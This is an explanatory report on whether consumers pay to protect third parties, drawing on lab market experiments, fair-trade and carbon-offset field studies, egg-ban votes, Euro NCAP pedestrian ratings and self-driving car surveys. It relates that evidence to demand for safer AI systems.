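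Prices can also fail to reflect buyers' scruples. Sutter and colleagues (2016), in *Where to Look for the Morals in Markets?*, studied markets in which each trade canceled a donation for measles vaccine. People traded less than in markets without this harm, but at almost the same prices. People with scruples stayed out, and the rest bargained as usual.

### Income, discussion and shared responsibility

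If people pay for strangers' safety only when they can afford it, demand should grow as they get richer. Bartling, Valero and Weber, in *Is Social Responsibility a Normal Good?*, tested this by raising buyers' incomes partway through a similar market. Moderate increases had little effect. Buyers clearly shifted toward less harmful products only after a very large increase, roughly comparable to the growth in China's income per person between 2006 and 2017. Sellers also raised their markups on the less harmful products, so part of buyers' extra spending became profit instead of preventing harm. An earlier and smaller experiment by Jana Friedrichsen had found the reverse. Richer buyers favored the responsible seller in 10.2 percent of their choices and poorer buyers in 17.7 percent, but each group had fewer than 20 buyers.

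Talking had a much larger effect than money. In *Public Discourse and Socially Responsible Market Behavior*, Bartling, Valero and colleagues (2022) let participants chat online for eight minutes about whether trading the harmful product was socially appropriate. The table shows what share of the products sold were harmless.

| | Zurich | Shanghai |
|---|---|---|
| No discussion | about 50% | 15% |
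| Everyone talks before learning their role | 96% | 59% |
| Everyone talks after learning their role | 87% | 49% |
| Only buyers and sellers talk, knowing their roles | 92% | 37% |

Shanghai students who talked before learning their roles bought a larger share of harmless products than Zurich students did without any discussion. Any of the Shanghai students might have turned out to be the victim, so they had an obvious reason to argue for protecting victims. Discussion also helped protect victims when only buyers and sellers took part, although they could have used it to reassure each other that the harmful product was fine.

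The experimenters' question may have hinted at the answer they wanted. In a later version they only asked people to discuss the upcoming market, and the harmless share still rose substantially. Discussion made participants more likely to believe that others cared about the harm and would act on it. Some of the effect came from thinking about the question, since the harmless share also rose when participants spent eight minutes writing down their views privately. In Shanghai, discussion raised it no more than private writing did.

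This suggests that willingness to pay is less a fixed trait than a response to what buyers expect of each other. A public argument about AI safety could therefore raise demand for safer systems. But when people could skip the discussion or leave early, the share of harmless purchases did not rise, even though most took part. These participants saw the fewest arguments for responsible behavior. Outside the laboratory, almost anyone can ignore a campaign about AI safety. However, people who had to read a discussion among others, without joining in, behaved nearly as responsibly as those who took part.

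People may also care less when they share the blame, an effect psychologists call *diffusion of responsibility*. Irlenbusch and Saxler (2015), in *Social Responsibility in Market Interaction*, paired people who could each earn up to 30 euros if a child in another city went without a donated school lunch. In some pairs one person decided alone, and in others both had to agree. Shared decisions tended to be more selfish, and much more so when the instructions called the two people a buyer and a seller.

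This effect differs from futility, because where both had to agree, either person could save the lunch by refusing. They seem to have felt less responsible merely because someone else shared in the decision. An AI system that helps a criminal may pass through a developer, a reseller and a business customer, and each can blame the others. But Irlenbusch and Saxler also found that more people refused to trade, even for large sums, when they could see what their partner had chosen in the previous decision.

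Someone who causes harm might pay to make up for it, as some air travelers do with carbon offsets. Irlenbusch and Saxler acknowledge that a pair might have done best by taking the money and donating part of it to the lunch charity. But they didn't tell participants beforehand how the lunches were funded, so few could have planned this, and the experiment doesn't show whether sharing the blame makes people less willing to compensate a victim.

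### Choosing not to know

A buyer can avoid a guilty conscience by not finding out who gets hurt. Jason Dana, Roberto Weber and Jason Kuang named this *moral wiggle room* in 2007. In their experiment, people chose between two payments to themselves without seeing how each would affect another participant. They could find out for free by clicking a button, but many didn't click and took the larger payment. Some people were therefore selfish when they could remain ignorant, though they would have been fair if they had known the consequences.

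Buyers can choose whether to look up a safety rating on a website. Bartling and colleagues tested a similar choice in Zurich. Buyers saw only prices unless they asked which products were harmful. They asked 73 percent of the time when the information was free, but only 42 percent of the time when it cost 1 point, or a quarter of a franc.

The share of harmless products was about 40 percent in both versions, slightly below the 44 percent in the original market. Most buyers who paid for the information bought a harmless product, while those who didn't nearly always bought a harmful one. Many of the buyers deterred by the fee would probably have ignored the information anyway. On this evidence, a rating that people can ignore may work almost as well as one they can't, because those who care will look it up.

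There are two reasons for caution. First, when information had a price, the researchers' estimate of how much buyers valued the third party's money fell by about half, to roughly 4 cents on the dollar. At that weight, a buyer would pay only about 2.5 points to spare someone the 60-point loss. Second, buyers in Zurich could not deceive themselves as easily as people in the 2007 experiment. As Bartling told GDI, someone who finds a very cheap product has to assume that somebody else is paying for it. A low price doesn't indicate harm in the same way for an AI system, because a cheap model may just be small or efficient. A buyer who ignores its safety rating can more easily believe that it hurts nobody.

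A rating would leave less wiggle room if it appeared beside the price, where a buyer would see it without looking for it.

### Do laboratory choices predict purchases?

People may behave better in a laboratory because they know researchers are watching. In *Fairness in Markets and Market Experiments*, Engelmann, Friedrichsen and Kübler (2018) checked whether people who are generous in the laboratory also buy more ethically outside it. A few days before the experiment, they emailed most participants and offered them free chocolate, either one fair-trade bar or a larger ordinary bar (two in some sessions).

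Participants then played a market game in which a buyer chose between two firms that set their own prices and wages. A third participant, the worker, earned the wage on each unit sold. In rounds where one firm charged more and also paid its worker more, buyers who had picked fair-trade chocolate bought 27 percent of their goods from that firm, compared with 11 percent for those who had picked ordinary chocolate. Afterwards, the fair-trade group was willing to pay an average of 31 cents extra for a fair-trade bar, and the other group 2 cents.

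So the laboratory market helped identify who would buy ethically outside it, but it was a much poorer guide to how much they would buy. Of the 36 buyers, 23 chose the fair-trade bar, but those 23 still bought most of their goods from the firm that paid less. The sample is very small, and the researchers acknowledge that they may have overestimated the differences.

The buyers responded more reliably to the price of fairness than to how much good it did. They bought less from the better-paying firm when its price was much higher, but a larger difference in wages clearly increased purchases on only one of three measures. If AI companies' customers behave the same way, a company might gain little by preventing twice as much harm, even if its customers would pay something for a safer system.

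Some evidence also comes from outside shopping. In Le Goff's interview *Sustainable Consumption*, Bartling cites a study of Brazilian fishermen in which those who cooperated more in a laboratory game used nets with wider mesh, which let young fish escape. But he adds that researchers can never be completely sure a laboratory result will hold in real life.

### Certain harm and a known victim

The Zurich design makes it unusually easy for buyers to act on their concern for others. They know what each product does without having to trust a company or a rating agency. The harmless product also works as well as the harmful one, so these experiments don't show how many buyers would accept a safeguard that made an AI system less useful.

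The victim in Zurich was another participant in the same session, which may have made buyers kinder. But when Bartling, Valero and colleagues replaced that person with a charity that pays farmers in poor countries to plant trees, they got much the same results, with and without discussion. Distance alone therefore doesn't seem to remove buyers' concern.

The harm was also certain. A buyer who chose the harmful product knew that someone would lose 60 points if that round counted. An AI safeguard might instead remove a one-in-a-million chance of a loss a million times as large. The expected loss would be the same, but these experiments don't show that buyers would still pay 5 points to remove that risk.

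Finally, each purchase in the laboratory decided what happened to one person. In Zurich it could also affect others, because each seller had only one product, and a buyer who took the last harmless one left later buyers with only harmful ones. But anyone who bought a harmless product could be sure of having spared one particular person a loss of 15 francs. A customer who switches to a safer AI system will probably never know whether the switch spared anyone harm.

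## Surveys and store experiments on ethical products

A fair-trade label on coffee means that farmers in poor countries got a better price, but the buyer never finds out which farmers gained or by how much. In *Do Consumers Care About Ethics?* (2005), De Pelsmacker, Driesen and Rayp had 808 Belgians compare coffees that differed in price, fair-trade labelling and other features. On average, people would pay 10 percent more for the label. Fair-trade coffee in Belgium cost 27 percent more at the time, and only a tenth of the respondents were prepared to pay that.

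Respondents varied widely around the average of 10 percent. About 11 percent valued the label so highly that the researchers call them fair-trade lovers, and another 40 percent merely liked it. A seller who charges 27 percent more depends on the lovers, even if other buyers sympathize with farmers.

People give more generous answers when the question is vaguer. In a 2000 poll cited by De Pelsmacker and colleagues, an average of 46 percent of Europeans said they would pay substantially more for ethical products. Yet labels for organic food, legally logged wood and goods made without child labor often had market shares below 1 percent. The difference between how ethically people say they shop and how ethically they do shop is called the *attitude-behavior gap*.

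Part of the gap between survey results and market share arises because surveys measure how many people would buy a product if they saw it, while market share also depends on how many shops stock it. If a tenth of customers want a coffee that only half of shops sell, its share can't rise much above 5 percent.

Stated demand also falls as the price rises. Bürgin and Wilken (2021) review several examples in *Increasing Consumers' Purchase Intentions Toward Fair-Trade Products Through Partitioned Pricing*. In one study, 87 percent of people would pay 5 cents extra for fair-trade strawberries that normally cost $1.50, but fewer than 35 percent would pay double. In another, more than 40 percent would pay up to 15 percent more for fair-trade coffee, but only 4 percent would pay 70 percent more.

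These survey answers still look high compared with sales. Von Grafenstein, Iweala and Ruml (2021), in *Information Source and Content*, surveyed 2,500 Germans, who were willing to pay an average of about 50 cents extra for a 100-gram chocolate bar with a Fairtrade label. But certified products had only 1.7 percent of the market in Switzerland and 1.5 percent in Sweden, among the highest shares anywhere.

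### Coffee in 26 American stores

To measure what shoppers will really pay, a researcher has to change only the label or the price in a shop. Hainmueller, Hiscox and Sequeira did this in 26 stores of a New England grocery chain (*Consumer Demand for Fair Trade*, 2015). The stores sold loose coffee beans from bins, and two of the most popular coffees were fair trade, though few customers would have noticed this.

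For four weeks, half the stores displayed a fair-trade label on those two bins. The other half displayed a label of the same size and color that gave only the coffee's brand, because any new label might attract customers. The stores then swapped labels for another four weeks. With prices unchanged, the fair-trade label raised sales of the two coffees by about 10 percent.

A second experiment tested whether customers would also pay more for Fair Trade coffee. Half the stores raised the price of both coffees by $1 a pound, under a sign that read "A Fair Price to Support Fair Trade!" The other half kept the usual price, under a similar sign. After four weeks the two groups of stores swapped.

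Sales of the more expensive coffee, a French roast, barely changed when its price rose from $11.99 to $12.99. Sales of the cheaper coffee, a blend, fell by about 30 percent when its price rose from $10.99 to $11.99. Many of its buyers seem to have switched to the only other coffee priced at $10.99, whose sales rose by about 16 percent.

In the chain's earlier sales records, a coffee's sales fell by about 4 percent for every 1 percent increase in its price. An 8 percent increase would therefore normally reduce the French roast's sales by about a third. The fair-trade message apparently prevented that loss, but it did almost nothing for the blend.

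The estimate for the French roast is imprecise, ranging from a fall in sales of about 13 percent to a rise of about 18 percent. Even a 13 percent fall is much smaller than losing a third. The older records also come from temporary discounts, when customers may stock up, so they may overstate how sensitive people normally are to price.

The chain didn't record who bought what, so nobody knows how the two groups of customers differed. They may have differed in income, but a comparison of stores in richer and poorer areas was inconclusive. The blend had also been one of the two cheapest coffees in the bins, and people who chose it for its price had no reason to keep buying it once it cost as much as most of the others.

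Hainmueller and colleagues cite a 2006 survey in which more than half of American coffee buyers said they would pay at least a dollar more per pound for fair trade. A dollar was then about a third of the average price. In the experiment, a dollar was less than a tenth of the price, but the blend still lost 30 percent of its sales when its price rose by that much.

Before the experiment, the chain charged nothing extra for its fair-trade coffees, which seems to be common among American coffee sellers. Certification can add so little to the cost of a bag that the seller absorbs it. A software safeguard that costs little per customer could reach AI users the same way, since buyers would only have to prefer it at an equal price.

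### Plywood, socks and clothes

Rode, Hogarth and Le Menestrel (2006), in *Ethical differentiation and market behavior*, describe two other store experiments in which the ethical version cost more. Two Home Depot stores in Oregon sold plywood with an environmental label beside unlabeled plywood. The labeled plywood made up 37 percent of sales when it cost 2 percent more. A department store in Michigan sold sports socks with and without a label about good working conditions. The labeled socks made up nearly a quarter of sales even when they cost 40 percent more, and their share varied with the price difference.

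The plywood result is hard to interpret. If customers had picked sheets at random from two equal piles, about half would have taken labeled ones, so a 37 percent share could come mostly from people who didn't look, with only a few who cared about the label.

The sock figure may not show stronger concern, even though 40 percent is a lot to pay for otherwise equivalent socks. More than half of the customers the researchers interviewed either had not noticed the label or did not understand it. Some may have paid the higher price by accident, and others might have paid it gladly if they had understood the label. Hainmueller and colleagues also point out that the store changed the price over several months, so other changes during that time could have affected sales.

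Hainmueller and Hiscox ran a larger test on clothing with Gap Inc., in 111 outlet stores of its Banana Republic brand, where most customers are looking for bargains. Labels about fair labor standards raised sales of a more expensive women's item by 14 percent but had no noticeable effect on cheaper items. In an earlier study, *Is There Consumer Demand for Fair Labor Standards?*, Hiscox and Smyth found that a similar label substantially raised sales of towels and candles at a store in New York City.

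In both the coffee bins and the clothing outlets, customers who were already buying the more expensive product responded best. This may be because an extra dollar mattered less to them, not because they cared more about farmers or garment workers.

*Do Information, Price, or Morals Influence Ethical Consumption?* (Andorfer and Liebe, 2014) reports a German experiment that tested whether information, a moral appeal or a 20 percent price cut would increase sales of fair-trade coffee in three supermarkets. Only the price cut had a statistically significant positive effect.

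The German and American results may not conflict. The American label told most customers something new about a coffee they could buy at the usual price. German shoppers could probably already tell which coffee was fair trade, and those who hadn't bought it had perhaps decided against paying more. The German researchers also had only three supermarkets, so they might have missed an effect as small as the 10 percent in New England.

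### A carbon offset at the checkout

The label in these store experiments was either present or absent, so they can't show whether buyers would pay more to do more good. Rodemeier (2025), in *Willingness to Pay for Carbon Mitigation*, tested this in February 2020 with about 255,000 visitors to one of Germany's largest online supermarkets. Customers could tick a box in their shopping basket to pay for planting trees. The standard offer was to offset 2.4 kilograms of carbon dioxide, the average emissions of one delivery, for 24 cents.

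Visitors were randomly assigned to one of several offers. Some saw a lower price, and others saw a larger amount of carbon for the same 24 cents. The company paid the difference in both cases but told only some customers that it was contributing. The table shows the share of buyers who ticked the box on their first visit.

| Offer | Company's contribution not mentioned | Company's contribution announced |
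|---|---|---|
| 2.4 kg for 24 cents (no contribution) | 13.5% | |
| 2.4 kg for 12 cents | 14.3% | 16.3% |
| 2.4 kg for 6 cents | 15.7% | 18.5% |
| 4.8 kg for 24 cents | 12.8% | 15.0% |
| 9.6 kg for 24 cents | 13.3% | 16.4% |

When the company didn't mention its contribution, offsetting four times as much carbon attracted no additional buyers. People were apparently paying for something other than the amount of carbon offset, which fits the warm-glow theory.

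When the company announced its contribution, the amount affected how many customers bought. Rodemeier estimates the carbon's value to customers by comparing their response to extra carbon with their response to a lower price. An extra 7.2 kilograms raised the share of buyers by about 3 percentage points, while a price cut of 18 cents raised it by 5. The extra carbon was therefore worth about three fifths of 18 cents, or roughly €15 a ton. The estimate is €16 when all the announced offers are included, and about zero when the contribution is not announced.

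Climate scientists estimate that a ton of carbon dioxide does about $185 of damage. Customers who paid €16 a ton would be valuing other people's losses at roughly 9 cents on the dollar, almost the same as the buyers in the Zurich laboratory. That may be a coincidence, since the figure falls to zero if the company doesn't mention its share.

Several months later, the company emailed customers a survey asking what they would pay to offset 2.4 kilograms. The average answer was 57 cents, or €238 a ton, about fifteen times the €16 from the experiment.

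The two figures aren't quite comparable, because the €238 includes whatever people would pay for the warm glow, while the €16 covers only the value of the carbon. But a simpler comparison still shows a gap. Survey respondents said they would pay an average of 57 cents for an offset that more than 86 percent of real buyers turned down at 24 cents. Even at 6 cents, with the company paying the other 18, more than four in five declined it. Taking part in the survey was voluntary, though, so the customers who answered may have cared more about the climate than the rest.

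Some customers may not have understood what a kilogram of carbon dioxide means. People who ordered more than once, and so saw different amounts, did respond somewhat to larger offsets even when the company didn't mention its contribution, though the result fell just short of statistical significance. A buyer who has seen only one safety score may also have trouble judging whether it is good.

The sums were also tiny, so the experiment can't show what the same people would do if an offset cost €50 and they had to think about it.

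### Why people pay less than they say

People may exaggerate their generosity to impress a researcher. Rode and colleagues found some evidence of this among students in Barcelona. In their laboratory market, one of three producers had higher costs because it avoided child labor, and the experimenters donated the extra cost to a charity that fights the practice. When this producer charged the most, it still made between 17 and 27 percent of sales. A producer with the same extra cost but no ethical reason for it made 2 percent of sales.

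Students who had bought goods in the ethical market later said they would pay less for ethical products than students who hadn't yet taken part. Spending real money may have made their answers more realistic, but some may have felt they had already done their share for the day.

Berberyan, Jastram and colleagues (2025), in *Attitude Without Action*, tried to make it harder for people to exaggerate. They showed 1,000 Germans lists of four clothing features, such as a low price, good quality, safe working conditions and no child labor. People had to pick the most and least important feature in each list, so they couldn't call everything important. By this measure, 728 people had ethical attitudes, and 429 of them said they had not bought ethical clothes. The real number could be higher, since people may exaggerate their purchases too.

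So a wish to look good can't explain the whole gap. People's stated values are also related to what they buy. When Andorfer and Liebe surveyed supermarket customers, a sense of personal obligation was the strongest predictor of fair-trade purchases, both those customers reported and those the researchers observed.

Price is the explanation with the most direct support, from the blend that lost 30 percent of its sales and the German price cut. Yet Berberyan and colleagues found that people who bought ethical clothes and people who didn't had similar views of how expensive the clothes were, and concluded that a high price doesn't explain the gap. That conclusion seems too strong, because two people can agree that a shirt is expensive when only one of them can afford it. In the same survey, people with higher incomes were more likely to act on their ethical attitudes.

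How a seller presents the price also affects what people buy. Bürgin and Wilken split the price of fair-trade products into a base price and a separate amount for fair trade, without changing the total. This raised purchases of the fair-trade product by 20 percent in an experiment designed to give participants a real stake in their choices. Buyers thought the higher price was fairer when they could see what it paid for. Similarly, the supermarket's customers bought more offsets when they knew that the company was paying too.

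There is less evidence for habit as an explanation. De Pelsmacker and colleagues list convenience and familiar brands among the things that often matter more to shoppers than ethics. But customers in New England quickly abandoned the blend when its price rose by a dollar, so they can't have been very attached to it. In the German clothing survey, inconvenience didn't distinguish people who bought ethically from those who didn't. Not noticing labels may be a bigger problem, judging by the sock buyers who missed the one on the socks.

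Doubts about whether a product does any good can also put people off buying it. In the chocolate survey, von Grafenstein and colleagues gave some people a leaflet in which the University of Göttingen reported that Fairtrade certification did not improve farmers' incomes or working conditions. Those people became less likely to say they would buy Fairtrade products. A leaflet in which the same university reported that certification did help barely changed people's intentions. Support from a retailer or the government did raise them, but no leaflet noticeably raised the premium people were willing to pay.

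This seems odd, because the supermarket's customers didn't react when an offset did four times as much good. Perhaps people want to know that a product works but don't care much how well it works. If so, a rating that shows an AI safeguard is useless could hurt its sales, but a rating that shows a good safeguard is four times better than another might not raise its sales much.

In the German clothing survey, only two of the seven possible obstacles differed clearly between people who bought ethically and those who didn't. Those who didn't saw less benefit to themselves in ethical clothes and felt less social pressure to buy them. Their ethical attitudes were almost as strong, at 6.9 compared with 7.5 on a scale up to 10.

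This is close to what one would expect if buyers act mainly in their own interests. But the survey can't establish whether the personal benefits and social approval came before the purchase or after it. Someone who buys an ethically made shirt may later find that it lasts longer, or make friends who approve of it. The result on social pressure agrees with the Zurich and Shanghai experiments, where talking to other people increased purchases of harmless products much more than extra income did.

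### Votes for cage-free eggs

How hens are treated depends on what people do as shoppers or voters. In 2016 about 78 percent of Massachusetts voters approved a law against selling eggs from hens kept in small cages. In 2018 about 63 percent of California voters approved a similar law. Yet most eggs sold in the United States in those years came from caged hens. Agricultural economists call this the *vote-buy gap*.

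Many people must have voted for the ban and still bought eggs from caged hens, unless voters shop very differently from everybody else, though the totals don't identify these people. If 78 percent of a group vote for a ban and only 20 percent buy cage-free eggs, then even if all of those buyers voted for the ban, 58 percent of the group voted for it while buying eggs from caged hens.

Such voters may be sincere, since a ban makes everyone switch at once, which buying a single carton can't do. Some may also not have known what they were buying, because ordinary eggs are seldom labeled as coming from caged hens.

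Rodemeier similarly found that customers who said they would pay more to offset carbon were also more likely to say they would vote for a carbon tax. So survey answers that greatly overstate what people will pay in a shop may still help predict which laws they would support. The carbon-tax vote was hypothetical, but voters in Massachusetts and California were making a real decision about which eggs they could buy.

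## Products that protect the buyer compared with products that protect others

Fair-trade coffee and cage-free eggs don't make their buyers safer, so sales of these goods can't show whether the same shoppers would have paid more to protect themselves. A closer comparison keeps the product the same and changes only whom it protects. Cars allow roughly this comparison, because for twelve years a European program gave each model one safety rating for its occupants and another for the pedestrians it might hit.

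### Two ratings for the same car

Euro NCAP, whose members include governments, motoring clubs and consumer groups, published its first crash test results in February 1997. Its engineers rate protection for occupants by crashing a car with dummies inside, and protection for pedestrians by firing objects shaped like heads and legs at the bonnet and bumper.

Carmakers were hostile at first and said the standards were too severe for any car to earn four stars for protecting its occupants. According to the European Commission, cars began earning four stars within months, and in 2001 the Renault Laguna earned five. Renault and several other makers started advertising their stars. But the Commission called the industry's response on pedestrians "very poor". Only one car had earned four stars for protecting pedestrians, and fewer than 7 percent of those tested had earned three.

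Sales followed the same pattern. In *Boost the market for safer cars across the EU* (2009), the European Transport Safety Council (ETSC) matched the ratings to the cars people in the EU bought in 2008. On average, those cars earned 88 percent of the points for protecting adult occupants and 36 percent of those for protecting pedestrians.

This is what one would expect if buyers pay for their own safety and not for other people's, but there are other possible explanations, including the law. From October 1998, new European rules required realistic front and side crash tests, which protect occupants. For pedestrians, the Commission and the carmakers reached only a voluntary agreement in 2002, which left out the best tests available. Van Ratingen, Williams and colleagues (2016) write in *The European New Car Assessment Programme* that this left Euro NCAP facing an industry unwilling to pay for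 safer front ends. Euro NCAP rated cars on how well they protected both groups, but carmakers had little beyond the rating to push them to protect pedestrians.

Makers could also advertise their best score and leave out the others. CarAdvice's *Tougher Euro NCAP overhaul* quotes Euro NCAP wondering whether its rating system was to blame for this. Still, makers presumably advertised the occupant stars because they expected the stars to sell cars. According to What Car?'s *Euro NCAP changes crash ratings*, Euro NCAP worried that manufacturers pursued high occupant scores to attract buyers and neglected other kinds of safety.

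Car buyers who wanted to protect pedestrians had little choice. The first car to earn four stars for pedestrian protection was the Citroën C6 in 2005.

Car size also matters. Sweden had the largest share of new cars with five stars for occupants, but the second-smallest share with three stars for pedestrians. This is probably because Swedes tend to buy large cars, which did well on occupant protection and badly on pedestrian protection, and not because they care less about pedestrians. People in southern and eastern Europe bought more small cars, which did the reverse.

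The cost of protecting pedestrians seems too low to explain the difference. British research estimated that the design changes needed to meet an international pedestrian standard would cost 27 euros for a small family car and 47 euros for a large SUV. The researcher expected the standard to prevent about 4 percent of pedestrian deaths and 12 percent of serious injuries in Europe. Each year, vehicles there killed about 10,000 pedestrians and people bought about 14 million new cars. Once every car met the standard, the standard would save roughly one life for every 36,000 cars sold.

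If a life is worth 10 million euros, the safer front end of one car is worth about 280 euros to strangers. A buyer who valued a stranger's loss at about 10 cents on the euro would pay 27 euros for it. If the buyer also counted injuries, a somewhat lower valuation would be enough. Buyers in the Zurich laboratory valued a stranger's loss at 9 cents on the euro. An average buyer with the same concern might therefore have been nearly willing to pay for the safer front end of a small car, but hardly anyone knew these figures, and no dealer offered the choice.

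### What happened when the ratings merged

In 2009 Euro NCAP replaced its separate star ratings with one overall rating. Van Ratingen (2008), then the organization's secretary general, explained the design in *The Changing Outlook of Euro NCAP*. Adult occupants would count for 50 percent of the score, children and pedestrians for 20 percent each, and equipment such as seat belt reminders for 10 percent.

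These weights alone would not have forced makers to do much for pedestrians. From 2012 a car needed 80 percent overall to earn five stars, and it could have reached that with no pedestrian points and full marks for everything else. So Euro NCAP also set a minimum for each part. To earn five stars, a car needed 25 percent of the pedestrian points in 2009, 40 percent in 2010 and 60 percent in 2012.

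Van Ratingen calculated that of 60 recent cars with five stars for adult protection, only 18 would have earned five stars under the new rating's 2009 rules, 4 under its 2010 rules, and none under its 2012 rules. Pedestrian protection was only one reason, because the new rating also covered whiplash and electronic stability control. Van Ratingen also had to estimate some of the missing results.

A customer who wanted a five-star car to protect their own family now also got some protection for pedestrians, whether or not they cared about it. MarkLines' *Euro NCAP adds Autonomous Emergency Braking assessment for 2014* (2013) reports that many more of the models tested in 2012 reached 60 percent for pedestrian protection than before. Volvo launched the V40 with a pedestrian airbag the same year, though the timing doesn't prove that it developed the airbag for the rating.

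The European Union also adopted a new regulation on pedestrian protection in 2009, so the European results can't isolate the effect of the rating. Australia partly avoids this problem because its government considered adopting the international pedestrian standard in 2011 but dropped the plan. The Australasian rating program, ANCAP, added a pedestrian minimum to its star rating in 2012 and raised that minimum in 2014.

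Paine and colleagues, in *Trends in Pedestrian Protection for Vehicles Rated by Australasian NCAP*, found that the average pedestrian score rose from 7.5 points out of 36 in 2001 to about 18 in 2011 and 25 in 2017. Most cars sold in Australia are imported, and their makers usually design them to meet European or Japanese law as well. But a car that only just meets the international standard scores about 18, so the researchers credit most of the rise from 18 to 25 to the rating programs.

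The rise in scores probably prevented some injuries. Paine and colleagues combined five studies of crashes and estimated that a score 10 points higher is associated with about 16 percent fewer serious injuries to pedestrians. However, some of the studies compared older cars with newer ones, and speed limits and other things also changed over those years.

Large customers also helped improve pedestrian protection. In 2012 the mining company BHP began to require five-star safety ratings for the light vehicles it bought and for those its contractors used at its sites. BHP may have been thinking mainly of the people inside the vehicles, but carmakers that wanted its business also had to meet the rating's minimum for pedestrian protection.

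After the ratings were merged, cars still generally did worse at protecting pedestrians than at protecting the adults and children inside, according to ETSC's *Europe's car safety framework needs 'overhaul'* (2016). Under Euro NCAP's current rules (2026), impacts with pedestrians and other people outside the car account for 20 of the 100 points for crash protection.

The merger suggests that makers could have protected pedestrians much earlier than they did, and that they acted once a law required it and a rating their customers already used counted it. It doesn't show how many customers would have paid for that protection separately.

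### The American checkmark

In the United States, the pedestrian checkmark that carmakers asked to delay has taken effect for 2027 models. According to NHTSA's *Trump's Transportation Department Releases First-Ever Pedestrian Safety Test Results*, 102 models from 10 automakers met the criteria. The checkmark is separate from NHTSA's star ratings, which still cover only front crashes, side crashes and rollovers, so a car can earn five stars without protecting pedestrians, as it could in Europe before 2009.

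When NHTSA announced the delay, it argued that the checkmark for pedestrian protection would work as earlier ones had. Forward collision warning and automatic braking had both spread widely after getting checkmarks. The share of vehicles with automatic braking good enough to pass rose from less than 5 percent in 2017 to more than 80 percent in 2023.

The effect of a safety rating could depend on who benefits from the feature it measures. A car that brakes by itself before hitting another car spares its owner an injury, a repair bill and perhaps a lawsuit. A softer bonnet protects pedestrians but does little for the owner. If the pedestrian checkmark spreads as quickly as the others did, that would be evidence against the idea that ratings work only when they concern the buyer. The first results can't settle this, because they show how many models pass now, not how many makers changed their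 designs.

American law is also moving slowly. A 2024 rule would require all new passenger vehicles to have automatic braking with pedestrian detection by September 2029. In November 2026, NHTSA proposed delaying this to September 2031, as Perez (2026) reports in *Feds Want to Delay Critical Automatic Emergency Braking Tech in New Cars*. The agency's head said the technology had not progressed as much as expected. Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety called the delay unnecessary.

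### Heavier cars

A heavier car protects its buyer partly by shifting risk onto other people, whereas turning down a pedestrian airbag leaves strangers no worse off than before. Anderson and Auffhammer (2014), in *Pounds That Kill*, used data on 4.8 million collisions in eight American states to compare crashes in which the victims' cars weighed the same but the cars that hit them differed in weight. An extra 1,000 pounds in the other car raised the victims' risk of death by 40 to 50 percent.

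In "Pounds That Kill," Michael Anderson and Maximilian Auffhammer estimate that the harm drivers cause to others in accidents would justify a gasoline tax of 97 cents a gallon, or $136 billion a year. A driver who uses 500 gallons a year would pay about $485. Without the tax, a family choosing between two cars can protect itself by buying the heavier one, and has no financial reason to consider the people that car might hit.

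If other families also buy heavy cars, much of the advantage disappears, because each family is then more likely to be hit by one. In 2008 the average car on American roads was about 530 pounds heavier than it had been twenty years earlier, according to *Vehicle Weight and Automotive Fatalities*, a summary from the National Bureau of Economic Research.

But people also buy large cars for space, comfort or towing, and they buy lighter ones when weight costs them enough. Average vehicle weight fell from 4,060 pounds in 1975 to 3,228 pounds in 1980, probably because of rising gasoline prices and new fuel economy standards. It began to rise again when gasoline became cheaper in the late 1980s. The growth in weight suggests that danger to others did little to stop Americans from buying heavier cars, but it doesn't prove that they bought them for their own safety.

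Buyers may also not know about the danger their car poses to others. Euro NCAP's frontal test in those years simulated a crash between two cars of similar weight and structure, and the results were comparable only among cars within about 150 kilograms of each other. A buyer could not tell from a heavy car's five-star rating what would happen to people in a lighter car it hit.

### Cars that would sacrifice their passengers

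A safer bonnet might cost a buyer 27 euros, but the self-driving car that Bonnefon and colleagues asked about might kill its buyer. They recruited about 1,900 Americans in 2015 through Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. The table shows the main results of all six surveys.

| Survey | Respondents | Question | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 182 | Should a car protect its passenger at all costs (0) or minimize deaths (100)? | Median 85 |
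| 2 | 451 | Should it sacrifice its passenger to save one pedestrian? | 23% approved |
| 3 | 259 | How likely are you to buy each car, if a family member rides with you? | Median 50 for the protective car, 19 for the one that minimizes deaths |
| 4 | 267 | How many of 100 points would you give a car that kills its passenger to save ten people? | Median 50 for morality, 50 for other people's cars, 33 for one's own |
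| 5 | 376 | Should the law require a car to sacrifice its passenger to save ten people? | Average about 40 out of 100 |
| 6 | 393 | How likely are you to buy a self-driving car with and without such a law? | Median 21 with the law, 59 without |

A car that kills one passenger to save ten pedestrians appeals only to buyers who value a stranger's life at more than a tenth of their own. If a family member is in the car too, two people die to save ten, and the threshold rises to a fifth. Buyers as generous as the average buyer in Zurich would turn down both cars. So the people who gave low scores in the third survey could still care a fair amount about strangers.

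The results of the last two surveys are harder to explain. A law on self-driving cars would apply to everybody, like the bans on eggs from caged hens, and would protect its supporters whenever they were on foot. But most respondents didn't want the law, and said they would be much less likely to buy a car that complied with it. So the wish to let others make the sacrifice can't fully explain the results. Some people may object to the government ordering anyone's death, or not trust software to recognize when a sacrifice is necessary.

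Bonnefon and colleagues conclude that a law that put people off buying self-driving cars could cause more deaths than it prevented, because the cars might prevent up to 90 percent of accidents.

Later writers have questioned how much the surveys reveal about buyers. *The social dilemma of autonomous vehicles* emphasizes the scenario with a family member in the car. *Human Biases Preventing The Widespread Adoption Of Self-Driving Cars* (2021) points out that respondents who imagined riding alone slightly preferred the car that minimized deaths. Most people drive alone, since cars carry fewer than 1.5 people on average. The preference among those who imagined riding alone weakens the claim that people refuse to risk their own lives for strangers, and suggests that many were protecting their families. The difference may not matter much to a carmaker, because a parent who drives alone to work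 still buys a car that will carry the children.

Respondents may also not have understood what they were rejecting. *Autonomous Vehicles an overview on system, cyber security, risks, issues* (2023) argues that the surveys gave them too little information about the death-minimizing car and its consequences. For example, the scenarios described a certain death, although a real buyer would face only a tiny chance of one. A fuller description might raise the score of 19, but the missing information could hardly explain why the same respondents liked the car better for other people than for themselves.

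*Human decisions in moral dilemmas are largely described by Utilitarianism* (2017) reports that people driving a virtual car made choices that mostly fit the rule of saving the greater number. This supports the moral half of the earlier result with behavior instead of opinions. It doesn't contradict the purchase scores, because deciding where to steer in a simulator is different from choosing which car to buy.

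Bonnefon and colleagues warn that their figures reflect opinion at the very start of a public debate and may not last.

### Computers that attack other people

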